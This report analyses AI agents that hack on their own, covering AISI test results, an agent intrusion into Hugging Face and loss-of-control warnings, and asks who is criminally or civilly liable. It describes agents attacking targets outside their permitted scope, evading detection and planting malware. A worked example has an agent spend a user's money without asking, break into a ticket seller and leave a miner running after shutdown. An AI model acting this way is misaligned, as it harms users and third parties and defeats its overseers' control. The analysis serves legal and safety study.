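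Zorz also reports that the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to alarms. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The model also succeeded in only 52% of Irregular's evasion tests, so an alert security team would have a fair chance of catching it, though many businesses have no such team.

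The scenarios also require an agent to attack without being told to, whereas AISI had told the models to attack Zero Energy. The institute therefore gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated security test to see whether it would attack targets outside the permitted area. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model invented false identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects. The institute had again turned off the filters meant to block such activity, and the assigned task was about hacking. An agent that books holidays should attack far less often, but nobody has published a comparable rate for everyday errands.

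Broad expert assessments are less alarming than these results might suggest, partly because they consider a more extreme danger. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control altogether, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. The first success on The Last Ones came in April, so the report's evidence on hacking, at least, is out of date.

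The UN panel's 40 experts, writing after the Hugging Face intrusion, define loss of control much as the EU's code of practice does, by whether people can still steer and halt the system. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three things that must coincide before people lose control of an AI system. Its goal must differ from what they intended, it must be capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings must leave it free to do so. He argues that all three came together in the summer of 2026. The panel warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, but it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its evidence is stronger for the claim that such failures can spread from one company to another than for any forecast of their size.

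### The case that ordinary defences would hold

Sceptics reply that these events are much less mysterious than talk of rogue AI implies. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests, they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Better password habits would have prevented a good part of this. The UN panel partly agrees, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face case.

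Evidence from human attackers who use AI supports this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September 2026, but says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency does not think established security practice is obsolete. Defenders also have AI. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, saying large technology companies now repair hundreds of weaknesses in a single update.

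A second group of sceptics thinks that describing the problem wrongly leads to the wrong remedy. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards poor solutions. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) faults the UN panel for treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem, when corporate liability is a tested response. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. This is a good point about responsibility, and it fits the missed warnings at OpenAI. It is a weaker reason to expect the damage to stay small, because a badly managed company can cause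 a large disaster.

There is a fairly convincing argument that existing defences would stop one agent's error from growing without limit. Markets can halt trading, banks can freeze cards, machines have safety valves and people can pull out plugs. But losses can reach the millions before any of these defences respond. Knight was ruined in forty-five minutes, in a heavily supervised market. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

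The margin is also shrinking. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the Zero Energy results, told all organisations that progress in frontier models changes their calculation of risk. The agency also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), although that warning mainly concerns deliberate attacks. The Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, argues that digital skill alone can keep defenders ahead only up to a point. If so, the simplest safeguards in the scenarios above may be the most valuable, such as a thermostat that no software can override.

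### The worked case

The following case is invented, with fixed amounts, to compare what different branches of law would do. A consumer subscribes to a general-purpose agent from an operator that built it on another company's model. She has saved her card in her account to pay for the subscription. One evening she tells the agent to earn her some money, then goes to bed.

The agent decides to resell concert tickets. Without asking her, it spends 4,000 euros from her card on tickets, reselling tools and rented servers, none of which brings in any money. A ticket seller limits how many tickets each customer can buy, so the agent breaks into the seller's system to get around the limit. The investigation, refunds and missed sales cost the seller 50,000 euros, but there is no physical damage.

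To make up for the money it has spent, the agent looks for free computing power to mine cryptocurrency. It finds a cold store's control computer, which the owner has left open to the internet with the factory password, and installs a mining program. The program overloads the computer, which stops running the cooling system and fails to raise the alarm. In the morning the user sees the card payments and switches off the agent, but the mining program keeps running. The cold store owner's frozen food, worth 300,000 euros, thaws and spoils. A worker slips on the meltwater and breaks a hip, an injury valued at 100,000 euros. The user, the operator and the developer did not tell the agent to do any of this, and none of them knew about it in time.

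Suppose a faulty update caused the agent's behaviour and reached 2,000 users. All of them lose money from their cards, 400 of their agents break into a ticket seller's system, and five find a badly protected cold store. Each loss is as large as in the single case.

| Loss | One event (euros) | Events after the update | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending from the user's card | 4,000 | 2,000 | 8 million |
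| Break-in at a ticket seller | 50,000 | 400 | 20 million |
| Spoiled stock at a cold store | 300,000 | 5 | 1.5 million |
| Injury to a cold-store worker | 100,000 | 5 | 0.5 million |
| All losses | 454,000 | | 30 million |

This example assumes that one agent in five breaks in. That is below the rate in AISI's simulations, but those simulations used hacking tasks with the filters off. If good safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, as OpenAI's early experiments suggest they might, there would be four break-ins, and the loss from them would fall from 20 million euros to 200,000, though the users would still lose their 8 million.

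Scaling up changes the kind of loss as well as the amount. In the single case, spoiled stock and personal injury make up 88% of the total. After the update, they make up less than 7%. The other 28 million euros is money lost without any physical damage, spread over 2,000 consumers and up to 400 businesses. Even the larger event would fall into the lowest category on Stix and colleagues' scale.

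## Whether anyone is guilty of a crime an agent commits

If a person had done what the agent did in the worked case, prosecutors could charge that person with breaking into two companies' computers. They cannot charge the agent, so they would need a case against its user, operator or developer. None of them wanted a break-in or knew about it in time to stop it. Whether that is a complete defence depends on how a country defines the crime.

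### The act and the guilty mind

Most crimes require an act (*actus reus*) as well as a guilty mind. The act consists of the forbidden conduct and any result the crime requires, such as damage to property. The guilty mind must be present at the time of the act, so learning of a break-in the next morning does not count as having intended it.

Prosecutors would probably find the act easier to prove. The user started the agent, the operator gave it tools and standing instructions, and the developer's computers usually worked out each step. A defendant could reply that giving a program a lawful task is not entering a stranger's computer, or that the agent's own choice of method came between the task and the harm. Courts have not settled this for AI agents. But they have never required proof that a hacker typed every command, and a person who releases a computer virus is responsible for the machines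 it infects.

The guilty mind is harder. People intend a result if they aim at it, and in many legal systems also if they know that it is practically certain to follow. They are reckless if they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. Negligence, which includes failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, is enough for a civil claim but for very few serious crimes. (Manslaughter by gross negligence is the best-known exception.)

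In the worked case, the user wanted to earn money, and the two companies wanted to sell a useful product. The companies may have known that agents sometimes break rules, but that is recklessness at most. A prosecutor therefore needs a crime that requires no more than recklessness for any of its parts.

### The American hacking statute

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The table lists the offences most relevant to agents.

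| Offence | Act | Guilty mind |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Entering a computer without permission, or going beyond the permission given, and obtaining information | Intentional access |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Unauthorised access that furthers a fraud and obtains something of value | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
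| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Unauthorised access that causes damage | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intentional access; nothing further about the damage |

The remaining elements are rarely hard to meet. The computer must be "protected", which in practice covers nearly every machine connected to the internet. Reading information counts as obtaining it. Damage includes making a system unavailable, and loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. An agent that gets into a company's database and reads the contents has therefore committed the act required for the first offence.

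In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) of the law firm Ballard Spahr argue that the offence of reckless damage could apply to an AI developer, because running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless disregard of a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must still have entered the computer intentionally and without permission, and a company can be extremely careless about containing its agents without intending to enter Hugging Face's systems. For the argument to work, a court would have to treat deliberately launching the test as intentionally entering someone else's system, which would be quite a strained interpretation.

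Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting weaknesses and guessing passwords. He wanted to show how poor security was and had tried to limit the copying, but the program spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The appeal court upheld his conviction because the statute required intent only for the unauthorised access. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but two of its offences, recklessly causing damage and causing damage and loss, still require intent only for the access.

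*Morris* would strongly support prosecuting someone who sends an agent into a forbidden system but doesn't expect the damage it does. It would help a prosecutor much less if the agent itself chose to enter, because Morris had written his program to get into computers he had no permission to use. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) is limited in the same way. The court let a civil claim go ahead over a remote software update that had done unintended damage, but the carmaker had chosen to send the update.

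### Whose permission counts

Entering a computer is a crime only if the access is unauthorised. An agent may have its user's permission but not the website owner's, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, used customers' passwords, which they had given it, to log in to their Amazon accounts and shop for them. Amazon says that it told Comet's maker, the AI company Perplexity, to stop, and that the visits continued. The court found that Amazon was likely to win on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm briefing. On this view, customers can share their passwords with an agent, but that does not authorise it to enter a site whose owner has refused it access. At the end of July 2026 the injunction was on hold pending an appeal.

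The ruling helps a prosecutor prove the criminal act, because the court applied ordinary computer-access law to the company behind the agent without asking whether a human had directed each visit. It is less helpful for proving a guilty mind. Amazon argues that Perplexity continued after Amazon had expressly refused access, whereas a company whose agent acts outside its instructions may never have heard of the system the agent enters.

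Breaking a website's rules is also not necessarily hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer entitled to search a database did not violate the CFAA by searching it for a forbidden purpose. An agent that buys six tickets through the ordinary website when the terms allow four is therefore unlikely to be hacking, but one that breaks into the seller's system to get around the limit could be.

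### British and European law

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows to be unauthorised. The conduct element is very broad, since anyone who starts an agent causes a computer to perform a function. But the required intent seems to be missing from the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya.

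Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer, and a defendant who was merely reckless about the impairment can be guilty. Section 3ZA covers serious damage, for instance to human welfare or the economy, and the maximum sentence in the gravest cases is life imprisonment. But under both sections the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. The British statute, much like the American one, can therefore punish hackers for damage they did not intend but cannot punish people who never meant to hack.

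Section 3A makes it a crime to supply a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for one of these offences. It fits a company that expects criminals among its customers better than a developer that expects its agents to misbehave on their own. An agent that misbehaves on its own probably commits no offence, because it has no guilty mind in law, so a developer that expects such misbehaviour does not expect an offence.

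An EU directive of 2013 likewise requires member states to punish intentional access without right. It also requires them to hold a company liable when poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit the offence for its benefit. That someone must be a person, so the rule does not cover a badly supervised agent, though it would otherwise fit one well.

Ordinary property crimes may be more useful when the harm is physical. In England, a person who recklessly damages another's property is guilty of criminal damage, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the person intended to enter a computer. An operator that knew its agents were interfering with refrigeration controls, and left them running, could be guilty if somebody's food spoiled. But the operator would have to be aware of a risk to property, and a general belief that agents are unpredictable would probably not be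 enough.

### Guilt without a plan to commit the crime

Courts may treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that this "willful blindness" requires a defendant to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The law firm Alston & Bird suggests that a court might apply this to an organisation that deploys powerful agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results. An operator that stopped keeping logs after complaints about break-ins would struggle to deny knowledge of them, but a user who was merely asleep while an agent ran would not meet the test, because sleeping is not a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

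If a poisoner sends a drink with a messenger who does not know it is poisoned, the law treats the poisoner as the killer and calls the messenger an innocent agent. A court could treat an AI agent the same way, or simply as a tool, if its user told it to hack. But the doctrine only attributes the act to the person behind it, who must still have the mental state the crime requires.

Guilt is harder to judge when the instructions were vague. According to Alston & Bird, the issue is whether the break-in was so foreseeable that launching the agent amounted to knowingly taking part. A consumer who tells a mass-market product to earn some money falls far short of that standard. The same instruction might be judged differently if it came from a security professional who had removed the agent's filters and said she did not want to know how it got the money.

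Companies raise a further problem because they have no minds of their own, so courts rely on the minds of the people who work for them. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) compares the American and English rules, both of which require a human with a guilty mind. An American company is responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. The English rule is narrower and covers crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority.

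Some American courts have also combined what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), so that a company can be guilty even if no single employee knew all the relevant facts. At OpenAI, a team noticed forbidden internet use in May, and staff examined a security alert in June. Together, they knew that agents had exceeded the limits of their tests, but not that the agents would enter Hugging Face in July.

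People can also become guilty by doing nothing about a danger they have created. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he realised he had started a fire and did nothing about it. A user or operator who finds that an agent's program is still running on a stranger's server might be in a similar position, although this would be a new use of the case. Someone who cannot stop the program can usually still warn the victim.

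### Whether prosecutors could charge a developer

Nobody had been criminally charged over the Hugging Face intrusion as of 13 October 2026, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). California's later claim under its own hacking law is civil. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone could be charged.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told the news site CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). His view is consistent with the department's own rules, which require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Kiran Raj, another former department official, similarly says in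 an Associated Press report that even if an agent did something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published reports would "read like a criminal indictment" if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". That is a fair description of the acts, but the case is difficult because an agent, unlike an employee, has no mind that a court can attribute to a company. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also told the hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and that he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

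Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke into a stranger's system could say it had not known they might, but that nobody can say so after the second, third or fourth case.

Kajunju's argument is a good one for recklessness but a weaker one for knowledge. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically sure that a worker will eventually fall to his death, yet nobody would say that it knowingly kills people. A developer with millions of users may likewise be sure that some agent will break in somewhere, without knowing where or when. The Justice Department's rule concerns the particular access charged. Repeated break-ins would be much stronger evidence of knowledge if one version of an agent had broken into a dozen ticket sellers in a week and its operator knew this but left it running.

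Prosecutors would also have to choose to bring a case. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, seems less interested in such cases. He told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime. A June 2026 presidential order made hacking with AI a priority for prosecutors but did not widen the CFAA. Bailey probably has the better reading of the current statute, and the points Ohm and Kajunju make are more persuasive as reasons to change it.

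### Agents that hire people

An agent with money can pay people to do what it cannot do itself. The "AI criminal mastermind" argument is that this could lead to a crime for which nobody is guilty. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent decides to achieve it by fraud. Through a website for odd jobs, it hires one person to rent a mailbox, another to collect parcels and a third to open a bank account. The fraud succeeds, but no human has a guilty mind, because the workers do not know what they are part of and the user asked for nothing illegal. The agent cannot be guilty either, because it is not a legal person.

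Small changes to this story would make somebody guilty. If the user wanted the fraud, she has committed it through innocent agents, however many layers lie between her and the victim. If the police cannot identify her, they lack evidence, but the law still covers what she did. The workers could be guilty too. In England, a person who dishonestly makes a statement for gain, knowing that it might be untrue, is guilty of fraud, and someone who opens bank accounts for a stranger at a suspiciously high fee may well meet that test. The companies could be guilty if they found out about the scheme and deliberately let it continue.

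So the argument holds only if the user was honest, the workers suspected nothing and the companies did not know. That can happen, especially if the agent splits the work into pieces too small to look suspicious. There could then be no one guilty of related crimes either. In England, money laundering requires property that comes from an offence, and a fraud committed without a guilty mind may not be an offence. A conspiracy charge would also fail if the only parties were the user and the agent, because a conspiracy needs at least two legal persons.

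But the same gap exists when an agent does everything online. Hiring people probably narrows it, because each worker might become suspicious, refuse or go to the police.

### Proposals for new crimes

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. Reports conflict on whether they have introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced. A day later, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote only of plans to introduce it. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" legislation. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

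The most detailed account of the bill's terms is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), so the official text may differ. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage, which mixes the standards of knowledge and recklessness. Roll Call reports a simpler outline from Hawley, in which AI firms would be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

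The words "should have known" would make a large difference because they describe negligence. Murphy promises in a press release that developers who do not put safety first will "face prison time". This part of the test would cover nearly every leading developer, because safety institutes and the companies themselves publish measurements of how well the models hack. A trial would therefore be about whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. Bailey doubts that changing the CFAA would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. The bill also faces political resistance because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

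Mishcon de Reya raise another possibility, an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. The crime would be the human decision to release the system, so a court would not have to attribute the agent's acts to anyone. But the offence would have to cover internal testing too, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so a company that carefully measured the danger could be easier to convict of recklessness than one that never assessed it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessments as a defence, but those documents would also prove that the company knew about the risk.

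Slabe avoids this problem by proposing an offence of failing to prevent harm. It is based on a British law of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In the AI version, the prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Ignorance would be no advantage, because a company that had never tested its agents would find this very hard to prove.

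The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it, much as if the system were an employee. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Slabe objects that such patterns may be hard to prove, and that a company's precautions would not affect its guilt.

The main objection to the failure-to-prevent offence is that the defendant has to prove its innocence on the central issue. Slabe accepts that this is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. British law already reverses the burden for employers, who commit an offence if their business exposes non-employees to health or safety risks, unless they can prove they did everything reasonably practicable. American law has also been severe at times. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme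 Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, though his fine was only 250 dollars. A reversed burden is easier to justify when the defendant is a company facing a fine and court supervision than when it is an executive facing prison.

Slabe also thinks a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about, which is optimistic while nobody agrees on what precautions are reasonable. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and advised that the test could continue, and two juries might well disagree about whether that was reasonable. Still, of these proposals, this one deals best with a company whose agents do harm that nobody there intended.

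### The worked case

On these facts, the user, the operator and the developer would probably all be not guilty of hacking under the American, British and EU rules. The agent spent 4,000 euros from the user's own card, but nobody committed fraud or theft, because no person was dishonest. Fairly small changes to the facts could change these conclusions.

| Change to the facts | Who might be guilty | Reason |
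|---|---|---|
| The user wakes at two, reads that the agent is breaking into the ticket seller's system and tells it to carry on | The user | She now intends the access that follows |
| The operator discovers the mining program while the cooling is failing, and neither removes it nor warns the cold store | The operator, perhaps | In England, criminal damage by failing to deal with a danger it had helped to create |
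| The operator stopped keeping logs after earlier complaints of break-ins | The operator, perhaps | Wilful blindness, if it believed that more break-ins were very likely |
| The developer's tests showed that the update made break-ins more common, and it released the update anyway | Probably nobody under the hacking statutes | The developer was reckless but did not intend any access |

The reforms would affect the last change most. Under the reported terms of the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer could be guilty because it knew what the agent could do and took no reasonable precautions. Slabe's offence would also apply if the harm passed the threshold. A single loss of 454,000 euros might not pass it, but the 30 million euros lost after the faulty update very likely would if the law allowed prosecutors to add up the losses from hundreds of separate break-ins. The operator's position would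 be less clear because it deployed an agent built on another company's model.

The cold store's owner might be more likely to be prosecuted than any of them. Workplace safety law in many countries punishes employers who expose their staff to avoidable danger, and the owner had left a control computer open to the internet with its factory password unchanged.

Courts in many countries can order a convicted offender to compensate the victims. Because there is nobody to convict of the hacking, the user, the ticket seller, the cold store's owner and the injured worker cannot recover any of the 454,000 euros in losses through criminal law.

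## Negligence by developers, operators and users

A negligence claim does not require a guilty mind. The victims in the worked case would have to prove each of four things on the balance of probabilities: that the defendant owed them a duty to take care (duty), that the defendant failed to take that care (breach), that the failure caused their loss (causation), and that a careful person would have foreseen that kind of loss (remoteness).

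An agent's unpredictability complicates all four, and many scholars conclude that AI needs new liability rules. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues instead that courts already handle similar uncertainty, such as whether a doctor's mistake made a patient worse, and that tort law needs only specific fixes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's panel takes much the same view of English law. Their argument is fairly convincing for an agent that injures someone or damages property, but less so for a fault that costs thousands of people money.

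### Who owes a duty

A duty of care is easiest to establish for physical harm. California law presumes that people must take ordinary care not to injure others or damage their property, and courts there need a good reason to make an exception, as Justice Cuéllar explained in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). English courts extend the law in small steps from earlier decisions, so it matters more there whether the defendant developed, operated or used the agent.

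Whittaker, who belonged to the panel's expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the panel thinks developers of narrowly targeted applications and careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The panel is more lenient towards developers of general-purpose AI, even for uses that were insufficiently tested.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the panel's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. An agent's operator is in a similar position, because a user who is asleep while the agent runs cannot detect its errors. But unlike the scanning tool, which can harm only patients, an agent can harm almost anyone with a computer online, and English courts are very reluctant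 to recognise a duty to an indefinite class of people.

A company may also take on a duty by issuing updates that deal with risks. The panel relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who controlled cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners whose coins had been stolen. A&O Shearman find the panel's view surprising, since it seems to penalise companies for being careful, but add that a company could instead be liable for withholding a safety update. A company that can change the behaviour of thousands of agents overnight with an update has a lot of control over them, which is a good reason to impose a duty.

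According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The panel compares such a developer to a knife manufacturer. That comparison does not fit an AI system that acts autonomously, and the panel considers liability highly likely when such a system causes foreseeable harm. A developer may therefore have a better defence if a criminal told the agent to break in than if the agent decided to do so itself.

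### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Scholars disagree about whether someone can be careless about an event they could not have predicted. Herbosch argues that they can, as long as they could have foreseen the general category of harm. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, which caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion. Likewise, it would probably be enough for an operator to foresee that agents sometimes take over other people's computers and stop them working, even if it could not foresee that its agent would mine cryptocurrency in a cold store.

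The outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), engineers spilled oil in Sydney harbour, and it later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges accepted that nobody could have expected this oil to burn on water, so the defendants were liable for fouling the wharf but not for the fire. The cold store's owner would describe its loss as damage from a hijacked computer, while the operator would describe it as thawed food.

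Herbosch also assumes "weak" AI, built for specific tasks such as driving a car, whose possible harms are easy to list. He accepts that the position may change as agents become more autonomous. The possible harms of a general-purpose agent told to earn some money are already harder to list, because the agent can do much of what a person can do with a computer. According to A&O Shearman, the panel also acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

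Published evidence has since made break-ins much easier to foresee. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, test results and known misbehaviour, and safety institutes publish their own test results. Courts consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have known, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it had not read these reports. For example, an operator building on GPT-6 Astra would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable after the UK AI Security Institute's report on the model's simulated attacks, though a court would be unlikely to expect a consumer to have read that report.

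Whether an agent's act was foreseeable also depends on when it happened. A break-in by an agent would have surprised most operators in 2024. The panel published its statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields, four days before OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. The statement's exception for unforeseeable acts therefore probably protects fewer companies now than it did when published.

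This evidence is weaker for physical harm, because none of the well-documented incidents involved any. A defendant could argue that it expected an agent might steal passwords but not that it might cause food to spoil. A court would probably reject that argument, because computers obviously control machinery and security agencies have long warned about the risk. The argument is still stronger than denying that agents break into computers.

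Failing to test a powerful agent is itself likely to be careless, so testing less in order to leave less evidence would be a poor strategy in a negligence case, though companies might be tempted to try it.

### What reasonable care requires

Very few cases about AI have reached the courts, so the standard of care for agents is unsettled. The precautions below are based on the incidents and scenarios described earlier.

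| Precaution | Developer | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check what the model does when a task is impossible, and repeat the check after each update | Try the agent on typical customer jobs; send updates to a few customers first | Start with a small job |
| Limited permissions | Train the model to stay within the access it has | Provide only the tools a job needs; cap spending | Use a card with a low limit |
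| Approval steps | Train the model to ask when its authority is unclear | Require approval for payments and for access to new systems | Read a request before approving it |
| Monitoring | Look for break-ins and warn operators about known faults | Keep logs and have someone respond to alerts, including at night | Check the results and report anything odd |
| A working stop | Be able to withdraw a faulty version | Be able to halt every agent and find programs they have left elsewhere | Know how to stop the agent and whom to tell |

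Herbosch derives two main duties for developers from existing law on software. They must make their software reliable and give adequate instructions for using it. A court would not expect a developer to keep testing until the software is perfect, because each further round costs more and finds fewer faults. A warning can make up for some remaining faults, but it does not help a third party, such as a ticket seller, who has never heard of the agent.

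People who see too many warnings stop reading them. Doctors who have to dismiss one computer alert after another may dismiss the one that matters, and a user who has approved forty harmless requests from an agent in an evening will probably approve the next without looking. People are also bad at watching a machine that almost always works. Herbosch would therefore slightly relax the standard of care for people who supervise AI through repetitive tasks. Operators should probably require approval only for the few actions that can do serious harm, such as large payments.

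He says the main issue for those who run an agent is whether it was reasonable to rely on that agent for that job, and to keep relying on it. A user who sees strange card payments and lets the agent continue has made a new decision, which a court can judge separately. The panel expects more of professionals. According to A&O Shearman, the panel thinks a professional who fails to check that an AI system suits the task, or to oversee its outputs, is likely to be negligent.

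Monitoring is useful only if it leads to action. OpenAI's alert in June, for example, did not stop the test. A stop button is also not enough if it leaves a planted program running, as in the worked case. An effective stop therefore requires a record of what the agent has left on other machines and a way to remove it or warn their owners.

### Weighing cost against risk

Safeguards cost money, and courts do not require every conceivable one. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the balance as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a defendant is careless to omit the precaution when

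B < P × L

Suppose an operator could prevent the mass failure in the worked case by spending 200,000 euros a year on safeguards. The failure would cost 30 million euros.

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected loss per year (euros) | Cost of safeguards (euros) | Careless to omit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600,000 | 200,000 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 150,000 | 200,000 | No |

The result changes at a probability of two-thirds of one per cent. Nobody can currently measure the risk that precisely, so expert witnesses who agree on the cost and the loss could still disagree about whether the operator was careless.

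The calculation also assumes that the safeguards remove the whole risk. If they only cut it from 2% to 1.5%, they save 150,000 euros a year and are not worth their price. A spending cap that costs 10,000 euros a year to run, by contrast, would pay for itself if it prevented one-sixtieth of the 600,000 euros in expected losses. Claimants will usually do better to identify one cheap precaution that the operator omitted than to argue that the operator should have spent more on safety in general.

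Herbosch would apply the same reasoning to agents, so relying on one would be acceptable if the cost of more training or oversight far exceeded the benefit. English courts weigh similar factors without using the formula.

### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

A claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. This is harder than showing that the agent caused the loss, because even a carefully made agent sometimes goes wrong.

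The faulty update in the worked case led agents to five cold stores. If proper testing would have reduced the number to three, two of the five losses were avoidable, but nobody can tell which two. Each owner can show only a 40% chance that proper testing would have saved its stock, so all five claims fail. If testing would have reduced the number to one, the chance is 80% and all five claims succeed, including that of the owner who would have lost its stock anyway.

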